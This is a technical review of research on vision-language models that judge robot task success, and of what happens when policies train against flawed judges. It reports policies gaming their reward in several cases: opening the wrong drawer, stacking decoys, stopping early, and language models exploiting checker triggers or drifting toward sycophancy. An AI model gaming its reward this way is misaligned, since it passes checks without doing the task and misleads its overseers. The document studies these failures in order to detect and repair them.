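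## How accurate vision-language judges of robots are

Counting the mistaken approvals in a loop like SIMA 2's requires a second judgment of each attempt. Several groups have had people judge videos of real robots and compared their judgments with those of vision-language models.

### A yes-or-no question about a video

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, an early study of this kind, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated judging success as answering a question about a video. They cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds and asked questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" People had marked the moment of success in each recording, so every clip had a correct answer. The researchers then trained Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, to give that answer.

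They also needed a rule for combining the answers from different clips. For a robot arm that inserts and removes gears, an attempt counted as a success if the judge answered no for the first clip and yes for the last. This rule accounts for the starting state, which Voyager's judge never received. In a simulated house, a yes for any clip was enough, which makes false positives more likely in long videos. If the judge wrongly answered yes to 5% of clips at random, ten clips would produce a false positive about 40% of the time.

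Du and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. A judge that always answers no scores 50%. In the simulated house, Flamingo reached 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks. People reach only about 88%, because they don't always agree with each other. On unfamiliar tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, Flamingo fell to 59.3%, and a detector designed specifically for the house fell to 49.9%.

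Changes in appearance hurt Flamingo's accuracy less. With the camera moved behind the gear basket, the accuracy of the special-purpose detector for inserting the large gear fell from 99.1% to 50.9%, while Flamingo's fell from 95.0% to 89.7%. The hardest test used videos from people wearing cameras during everyday activities. Flamingo scored 99% on the videos it had trained on and 62% on new ones. Without the extra training, it did little better than chance in the house and on these videos, so general training on internet data wasn't enough in 2023.

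### Grades, progress and preferences

A yes-or-no answer gives no credit for a near miss. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means everything is right.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give a judge little chance to learn what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues therefore made failures out of successes in two ways. They kept some videos whole but changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short before the robot finished. They added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people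 score robot policies on one type of arm. They then trained two sizes of an open model, Qwen3-VL, on the resulting set of about 45,000 graded examples.

The RoboReward paper tested 22 models on 2,831 videos with human-checked grades. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 of a grade on average, compared with 0.892 for the same model before training, 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for a Gemini model specialised for robots. Errors varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward was off by 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

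Training the smaller RoboReward model without the made-up failures raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450, but barely changed its error on the RoboArena videos, where the failures are real (0.806 with the made-up failures, 0.797 without). The other test videos contain successes and failures made by the same two methods as the training data. The experiment therefore shows that RoboReward learned to recognise made-up failures, but not that these taught it much about real ones.

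According to a survey by Liang and colleagues, the model in *Robometer* (2026) estimates progress and whether the task is complete at every frame, and judges which of two attempts is better. It learns from frame timing, recorded outcomes and automatically generated preferences between attempts. Its training data contains more than a million attempts, some failed or clumsy, by 21 types of robot.

A model's scores can contradict its preferences. It might give one video a 4 and another a 3, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, found such contradictions in about 20% of the pairs that GPT-5 mini had labelled for training. The preferences matched human experts better than the scores did, so they changed the scores to fit the preferences. For example, if a model ranks four videos from worst to best but has scored them 1, 3,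 2 and 5 in that order, the method averages the two scores that are out of order and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

Repairing the training labels removes every contradiction from them by design. On new videos, the scores and preferences of a model trained on the repaired labels agreed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the smaller RoboReward model and 68% for GPT-5 mini. So even after the repair, a judge's answer often depends on whether it is asked for a score or a preference.

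### Four kinds of misleading attempt

Almost any reasonable score rises during a successful attempt, because the robot moves towards the goal as time passes and the task is done at the end. Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around attempts in which movement towards the goal, elapsed time and task completion don't coincide. It has 1,117 videos of real robots controlled by learned policies, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. They used it to test 27 evaluators, including versions of RoboReward and Robometer and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

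| Contrast | Example from the benchmark | Why it can mislead a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion, but the plant gets no water | The movement looks like a success |
| Wrong destination or broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | The grasp, the carrying and the release all go well |
| Achieved result later lost | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Earlier frames show real progress |
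| Missing decisive view | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while its wrist camera faces the drawer front | The video doesn't show the result |

In the book task, for example, annotators divided the job of putting the books back into four parts, each with a rule for whether it kept its credit. The robot completed two parts, but at 19.6 seconds it swept the shelf and the shelved book off the table, and the label dropped to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video. Five scores dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell. Flora-Rewarder, a model that grades attempts much as RoboReward does, stayed near 0.5. PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the accident.

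### Finished attempts are easier to rank

The best evaluators were good at comparing finished attempts. Liang and colleagues picked the attempt with the highest final score for each of 28 tasks. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, that attempt was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Final scores also worked well as a filter. All of the attempts in Robometer's top-scoring tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

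The evaluators differed much more on attempts designed to mislead them. The researchers took 34 failed attempts with either a motion that had no effect or a broken constraint, and counted how many scored at least as high as a typical fully completed attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. With only 34 attempts, the gap between 3% and 9% is two videos, so the order of the top three means little, but the gap between 9% and 72% is too large to dismiss.

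### Step-by-step credit leans towards the clock

A reward that guides a policy through a task has to be accurate during the attempt as well as at the end. Liang and colleagues compared frames one second apart and checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task's state. Of the 17,381 changes in state, 1,702 were decreases.

| Evaluator | Complete attempts among its top tenth | Falls it caught | Falls it reported that were real | Correlation with elapsed time on successful attempts |
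|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 93% | 4% | 21% | 0.81 |
| Robometer-4B | 100% | 26% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 90% | 47% | 17% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 87% | 24% | 74% | 0.90 |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 29% | 12% | 0.41 |

RoboReward is an excellent filter but almost useless for detecting setbacks as they happen, because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Flora-Rewarder detects nearly half of the setbacks, but five out of six of its detections are false alarms.

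The last column is a common measure of a reward model's quality, and it can be very misleading. A program that ignores the video and returns the elapsed time scores a perfect 1.00 but never detects a fall. Nine in ten changes in the benchmark are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" is also hard to beat. Even on a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight, that program did better than half of the specialised evaluators that used one camera.

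On attempts that lost progress or ended unfinished, 17 of the 27 evaluators gave scores that usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. This happened on 75% of those attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference between the scores' correlations with time and with task state was often small, though, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

Wrong destinations were the hardest setbacks to notice. When general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol received the whole video, they caught 12% to 39% of the setbacks that followed a drop or a failed release, but at most 6% of those that followed a placement in the wrong spot. Unlike a drop, a neat placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. In the basket example, the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full completion.

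Some of the missed falls are less serious than they sound. About half of the 1,702 occur when a try at one step, such as a grasp, fails and the benchmark's labels withdraw the temporary credit they gave during the try. An evaluator that gave no credit until the grasp worked would miss that fall, although its score would be sensible. The data also contains few cases where an achieved result is lost, with 66 one-second changes from only seven attempts. Robometer caught 55% of these changes and RoboReward caught none, but seven attempts are too few to rank the two reliably.

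Accuracy also depends on how the models are asked. When general models compared two frames at a time instead of scoring the whole video, they all caught more falls but raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36% of falls instead of 24%, but the share of its reported falls that were real dropped from 74% to 33%.

### When the camera misses the result

About a third of the benchmark's videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, and 28 show too little to judge it at all. Hiding the decisive evidence made step-by-step credit less accurate for 24 of the 26 evaluators tested on single views. None of the evaluators could report that the view was insufficient.

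The errors can go in either direction. In the drawer example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the finished attempt a score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, so a policy trained on the wrist view would have received almost no reward for a success. When the task wasn't visible, most general models that compared pairs of frames still reported progress most of the time.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt for comparing two frames required an answer of +1 or −1 and told the model to pick the likelier direction if the images were ambiguous. The prompt for whole videos required a number for every frame, and the general models returned almost constant scores, which is reasonable when the view is missing. So the benchmark shows that these judges have no way to report a missing view, but not that a model like GPT-6.1 Sol would fail to recognise one if the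 prompt allowed that answer. The distinction hardly matters for training as long as the reward has to be a number.

More cameras help some evaluators. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, its score for direction, averaged over rises and falls, increased from 0.635 with one view to 0.727 with three synchronised views. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a model with separate inputs for each camera, also improved. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not.

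### Attempts that people reject

A robot can complete a task in a way that nobody would want. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour. They compared three judges with human rankings from RoboArena. The judges were ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them; GVL, which prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to score the frames of a video; and Robo-Dopamine.

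The researchers took every pair of attempts at the same task that people had scored differently and checked whether the judge ranked the same attempt higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The judges agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

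In one video, a two-handed robot is told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three judges still give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some outside the plate, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. Both attempts move towards the goal, so a judge that has mainly learned what progress looks like will give them high scores.

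These results look much worse than the rankings in RRM-Bench-1K, but the two studies measure different things. Liang and colleagues ranked attempts by how complete they were at the end, while the RoboArena scores can also reflect care and safety. Tian and colleagues also scored each attempt by adding up the reward from every step. A slow attempt can collect more reward this way than a quick one, so the judges' scores for the last step might have agreed with people better than these totals did. The best general models in the later benchmark are also newer than GPT-5.

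Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of data on robot failures. A chatbot can produce thousands of bad answers an hour at little cost, but a robot has to fail in real time on real hardware, and someone has to clean up afterward. Most robots learn by imitating demonstrations, so dataset builders usually discard failed attempts.

The researchers added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Videos of the failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on the simple tasks, and step-by-step scores for a bad attempt improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. Nobody had written such scores, so the researchers had GPT-5 score pairs of attempts ten times and kept a version that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had.

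The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the test tasks, so the result shows that a judge does better when warned how a particular task goes wrong. It doesn't show that seeing failures on one task helps with others, which a general-purpose reward model would need.

Tian and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that more data wouldn't help because cameras miss forces, sounds and touch. They reply that people judged these attempts accurately without such signals. That reply works when the decisive moment is on camera, which isn't always the case in RRM-Bench-1K. Another is that judges should report their uncertainty, which would avoid the need for dangerous data. They reply that nobody can estimate how often a judge approves failures without showing it some failures, which seems right.

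### Judges trained on failures

Training on failures does help when they come from the policy that the judge will assess. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a policy several times from the same starting positions and collected successful and failed attempts. They then trained a model on pairs of images. Some pairs came from one successful attempt, and the later image counted as better. Others paired images from a success and a failure at the same moment, and the image from the success counted as better.

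The differences between the images can be tiny, since a gripper that is one millimetre off may miss its object. Gemini 3 chose the right image 54.7% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks, barely above chance. The trained critic reached 93.6%, and a version trained only on successes reached 88.6%. Leaving out the failures lowered accuracy only slightly overall, but by 26% on the pairs that compared a success with a failure. Part of the remaining error may come from the labels, which always count one attempt as better, even though two attempts with the same start look nearly identical in their first frames.

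The researchers then used the critic to choose among actions the policy proposed, based on a video model's prediction of each outcome. This raised the policy's success rate by an average of 11% across their real-world tasks.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is a larger test of training on failures. It trains an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 attempts, including real robot failures. The model gets the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and gives the probability that the task is complete at the end. A dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt counts as a failure.

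| Judge | Balanced accuracy on a familiar robot (268 attempts) | Balanced accuracy in unfamiliar labs (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Its starting model, with the same images | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with four images | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Robometer-4B, with the full video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

The training improved RoboJev on the robot it was trained on, but not in labs or on robots that were missing from its training data. Even on the familiar robot, RoboJev beat the starting model by only about one percentage point on the two tasks that Chen had kept out of the robot-specific training. Chen had also examined the test sets during development, but that would tend to inflate RoboJev's scores, so it can't explain the lack of improvement in unfamiliar labs.

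Training a judge on more attempts can also make it worse at judging attempts unlike those it trained on. For some of the data, Chen penalised RoboJev for departing from its starting model's answers. In a single comparison on attempts from unfamiliar labs, a version trained without that penalty ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the released version.

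Robometer's low figures come partly from its cut-off. In unfamiliar labs, it scored a random success higher than a random failure 82% of the time, but its yes-or-no verdicts were right only 59.8% of the time. SIMA 2's threshold of 50 could cause the same problem. The problem is milder for RoboJev, whose probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in unfamiliar labs, where they were often too low. Anyone using RoboJev in a new lab would need labelled attempts from that lab to choose a cut-off.

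Chen's training labels also limit what RoboJev can learn. About 10,000 of the attempts came from public videos without reliable labels, so Chen used only videos on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged a video and disagreed, Chen excluded it. This removes many doubtful labels, but mistakes that the models share remain in RoboJev's training data.

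For a last test, one person labelled 200 public robot videos, 135 of which had a clear outcome. RoboJev judged 126 of those correctly (93.3%), and the frontier models that Chen tested were within one or two videos of that. The person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in the other 65 videos, and Chen left them out of the accuracy figure, but RoboJev gives a probability of success for them too.

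## What training against a flawed judge does to a policy

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of videos, but a policy in training makes more of whatever the judge rewards.

### Rewards for resemblance

Some judges compare vectors instead of answering a question. One network turns the agent's recent behaviour into a vector, another does the same with the instruction, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents on such rewards in three games in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), and found that they often did worse than agents without such a judge.

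Two properties of the similarity score produce false positives. Instructions that share most of their words, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", can have similar vectors, so an agent that takes the wrong pill may still collect the reward. The score also depends very little on whether the agent finished or on the order of its actions, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may collect the reward just by picking up the tool.

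Huang and colleagues tested the networks on altered versions of recordings that had matched their instructions. They reversed the recording, put "do not" in front of the instruction, or joined two tasks and then swapped or cut one of the parts. None of the altered pairs should have scored well, but the networks still gave them high scores.

They then trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge (a hard Atari adventure), a long navigation task in Minigrid (a simple grid world) and Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft). Each agent had a list of expert instructions to follow. The table shows results for one of the two similarity judges they tested. Higher numbers are better. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things.

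| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with the fix (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity with the fix, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge even paid agents for falling off cliffs.

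Huang and colleagues built two artificial judges with known faults to find out whether false negatives or false positives do more harm. The first didn't reward some of the places it should have. The second rewarded all the right places but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at some wrong ones. Scores fell further with the second judge. The comparison isn't quite even, because the false positives covered a percentage of the whole map, while the false negatives removed a percentage of the far fewer places that deserved a reward.

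Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that treats the judge's score as an estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose the goal pays 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. An agent 10 steps from the goal can expect about 0.90, and one 50 steps away about 0.61. If the judge credits an instruction that the agent never carried out, the agent still has to go back and do it, so the estimate might be 0.90 where the true value is 0.61. Earlier work proved a limit on how far a policy trained with such estimates can fall short of the best one. Huang and colleagues show that a single overestimate can break the condition for the tighter version of that limit, while underestimates leave it intact. A looser limit allows for slower learning but doesn't prove that it happens, so the experiments matter more here than the theorem.

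Their fix, BiMI, changes how the judge pays. It pays only when the similarity passes a high threshold, which they set using examples of correctly executed instructions, and it pays once instead of at every step. It also pays less for instructions that trigger often:

reward = 1 − p

Here p is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the similarity passed the threshold. An instruction that passes at 2% of steps gives a reward of 0.98. If "climb the ladder" passes at 60% of steps, the judge is probably accepting unrelated behaviour, and the reward falls to 0.40.

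BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, but the novelty bonus alone did much better, and adding the repaired judge to the bonus raised the score by only two points. In Crafter, the full fix made the judge worse, and every agent with a similarity judge scored below the agent without one. Adding the repaired judge to the novelty bonus clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. So the fix mostly reduced the harm the judge did. Huang and colleagues note that they chose tasks with extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the damage from false positives. On easier tasks, some credit for partly correct behaviour could help the agent explore.

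### Errors that a policy can repeat

The largest body of evidence on judging errors comes from training language models to solve problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies from this area in *Checking the Checkers*. They distinguish random errors, which the policy can't influence, from errors that depend on something in the answer, which the policy can learn to trigger or avoid.

When a judge's errors are random, most of their effect can be predicted from J, the share of successes that the judge passes minus the share of failures that it passes. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average difference in reward between a success and a failure is 80% of what it should be, and learning slows in proportion. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 they train the policy to fail. In one study, flipping the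 verdicts on 40% of the questions reduced J to 0.2, but the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts.

Errors that the policy can trigger are far more harmful. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse, because the model gained too little from using it. A language model used as a judge similarly accepted stock openings, and the policy trained on its verdicts ended up answering "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

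False negatives can also lower the final result, and a policy can learn to avoid them in unwanted ways. One model answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English. But at the same J, false positives lower the final result more. With J at 0.3, a model trained to write code scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

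Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A robot can't fool its judge by typing a particular word, so we can learn little about robots from the exact figures. The distinction probably still applies to robots, because a robot can repeat a movement that its judge mistakes for success.

### Judges that seldom say yes

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg. The judge, Qwen3-VL, watched the video and answered whether the robot had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often approved attempts in which the robot had only picked up the nut.

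Their method, Demo2Reward, changes only the prompt. It starts with as few as three recordings of the task done correctly and cuts each one at every possible moment, which gives many clips of unfinished work and some of finished work. A second model rewrites the task instruction, and Demo2Reward keeps the new version if it raises this score:

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

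Because the weight is small, the score depends almost entirely on rejecting unfinished work. A prompt that always led to a "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search sometimes got stuck on such prompts. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

On a can-moving task, the original prompt accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The rewritten prompt accepted no unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the finished ones. J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, fell from 0.74 to 0.69, which would make the judge slightly worse if its errors were random. But policies trained with the rewritten prompts did clearly better, because they could no longer get reward by stopping early. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the rewritten prompt led to about the same success rate as a hand-written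 success check.

The drop to zero comes from the same few recordings that the search used. Every unfinished clip is the beginning of a successful attempt, so the clips contain no dropped objects, spills or wrong objects. A judge that can tell when a good attempt is finished may still approve a bad one that ends in a similar pose.

VLMeg, the system in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, calls its judge, GPT-5.5, only when an attempt looks promising. At the start of each attempt, a video generator adapted with three to five good recordings makes a video of the task succeeding from the robot's current position. A small network compares each camera image with the last part of that video. If no image is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward. Otherwise GPT-5.5 gets the most similar image, the starting image and the final frame of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.

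The choice of images greatly affects the judge's accuracy. On 20 images from a faucet task, half of which showed a robot in almost the right pose next to an untouched faucet, GPT-5.5 was right every time when it also had the two reference images and 42% of the time without them. On 20 other images, in which the arm was far from the expected pose, it recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It therefore labelled one in five images of each kind a success, so its answers did not distinguish success from failure (J = 0).

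VLMeg outperformed five specialised reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer, on 12 simulated tasks that the robot learned from scratch. It also beat RoboReward on three tasks with a real arm. Learning from scratch is a hard test for those reward models, which are mainly used to improve policies that already partly work. VLMeg also rewards the robot for imitating the generated video. Without the judge, a robot can earn that reward by copying the arm's movements without ever moving the object.

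People still wrote a separate prompt for most tasks. The one for pressing a button specifies that a partly pressed button is not finished, to prevent a particular false positive. The filter also withholds the success reward from a robot that finds a good method different from the one in the video.

### The wrong drawer

In all these cases the trained policy had a low success rate, so an ordinary test would have found the problem. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes damage that develops while the success rate rises.

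The simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the simulator records a wrong-object failure. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% and failed in some other way, usually by achieving very little, in the remaining 68.7%.

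Luo and colleagues trained this policy for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. The reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran policies trained on each reward, without further training, on a real robot arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one.

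| Policy | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In the simulator, training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. All five Robometer runs showed this pattern, as did three more on a second machine. On the real robot, the rate of wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled. Each real-robot figure comes from 120 trials, and the 14.2-point gap between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

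RoboReward has the same problem as Robometer. Training on it raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures reached that threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

The increase in wrong-drawer failures came mainly from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. After training, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly taught the robot to open a drawer where it had previously achieved nothing, and the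 reward hardly distinguished between drawers.

### Why the accuracy check passed

A sensible check before using Robometer is to test it on the starting policy's attempts, usually by measuring AUROC. This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

That figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Among the starting policy's 424 failures, 352 were of the ordinary kind, and Robometer ranked successes above them with an AUROC of .914. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures, for which the AUROC was .539, little better than guessing. Weighting each by its share of the failures gives the overall figure:

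0.83 × .914 + 0.17 × .539 = .850

Five in six failures were easy to recognise, so they dominated the result. As training replaces these easy failures with wrong-drawer attempts, the comparison Robometer is bad at becomes more important.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer's score does depend on the type of task. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher than before (.75 instead of .68), and those that had opened the top drawer scored about the same (.60 instead of .62). The score reflects that the robot opened a drawer, but it hardly depends on which drawer the instruction names.

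The other common check is whether success rises during training. That check also passed, because opening either drawer earned far more reward than ordinary failures did.

### How much each outcome grows

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a rule that also predicts them. Suppose training seeks a high reward but pays a price for moving away from the starting policy. Let q be an outcome's share of the attempts before training, p its share afterwards and r its reward. The best new shares are the ones that maximise

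Σ p × r − β × Σ p × ln(p / q)

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero when the shares haven't changed and grows as they move away from the old ones. The number β sets its price, so a small β allows large changes. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, which means that r − β × ln(p / q) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for p gives the rule:

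new share ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the new shares add up to 100%. The table applies the rule to the drawer task. The old shares are measured, but the rewards and β (0.4) are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Old share | Reward (invented) | exp(reward / 0.4) | Old share × exp | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
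| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 77.1 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 63.2 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 113.3 | 45% |

The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow by about three quarters, while the share of all other outcomes shrinks. The result is close to what Luo and colleagues measured after training on Robometer (27%, 25% and 48%), but the inputs here are invented, so the match is not evidence for the rule.

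Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, so a wrong-drawer failure can become more common without outscoring a success. Robometer's real average rewards were .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-drawer failures and .32 for all attempts, so both outcomes were bound to increase.

Stronger optimisation favours the behaviour with the highest reward. If the wrong drawer earned 0.7 instead of 0.6 and β were only 0.05, the same formula would give 14% successes and 86% wrong-drawer failures. Something similar happened in a version of the experiment that froze the policy's network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns from which the policy generates its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice that, but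 the problem is harder to detect under gentler optimisation because the success rate improves.

The same condition applies to chatbots that learn from human ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, compared the scores public reward models give to answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward.

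### A prediction made before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it on a new task before training anything. A robot had to put a bright red cube, not the decoy cube beside it, on a wooden block. The starting policy mostly chose cubes by position, regardless of colour. Because stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the correct cube, those are the two outcomes to compare. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whether or not it was the right one.

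With a decoy of nearly the same red in the second position, the rule predicted that training would increase wrong stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the two cubes swapped, it predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. In the third arrangement, the target was in the first position and training used both a near-red and a blue decoy. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, which outweighed its bias toward the second position, and wrong stacks again disappeared, as predicted. Training on the simulator's signal removed the wrong stacks in every arrangement.

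This leads to a check that anyone can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right for all nine sets of training runs, and Luo and colleagues had made the prediction beforehand for seven of them. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. Robometer's average score there was .59 for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures and .10 for all of that policy's attempts, so the check gives the same warning.

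The last step requires judgment, because the right comparison is with all attempts on the drawer task but only with correct stacks on the stacking task. With the cubes swapped, stacks of the decoy scored about .52, well above the .34 average for all attempts, so comparing them with all attempts would have led a user to reject a judge that turned out to be harmless there. A user has to know which behaviours the policy is choosing between, and that may be hard to tell for a robot with a wider range of tasks.

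### Putting the other drawers back

A judge that fails the check needs repair, because gentler training only delays the problem. With the second starting policy, wrong-drawer failures rose by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40, so there was no safe point to stop.

Luo and colleagues' repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they copy the state of the simulator, move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and render the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show a robot arm in front of an upper drawer that hasn't moved, and the attempt gets a low score. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27, while successful attempts kept nearly all of their score.

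Training on the re-rendered images raised simulator success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's own signal. On the real robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and correct ones rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

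Two other simple repairs failed. One rule set the reward to zero whenever an object that the instruction didn't name moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule turned those successes into false negatives. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The other repair subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

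A small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on 384 labelled attempts did raise success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no further gain, so for this one task a few hundred labels were more useful than a general-purpose reward model.

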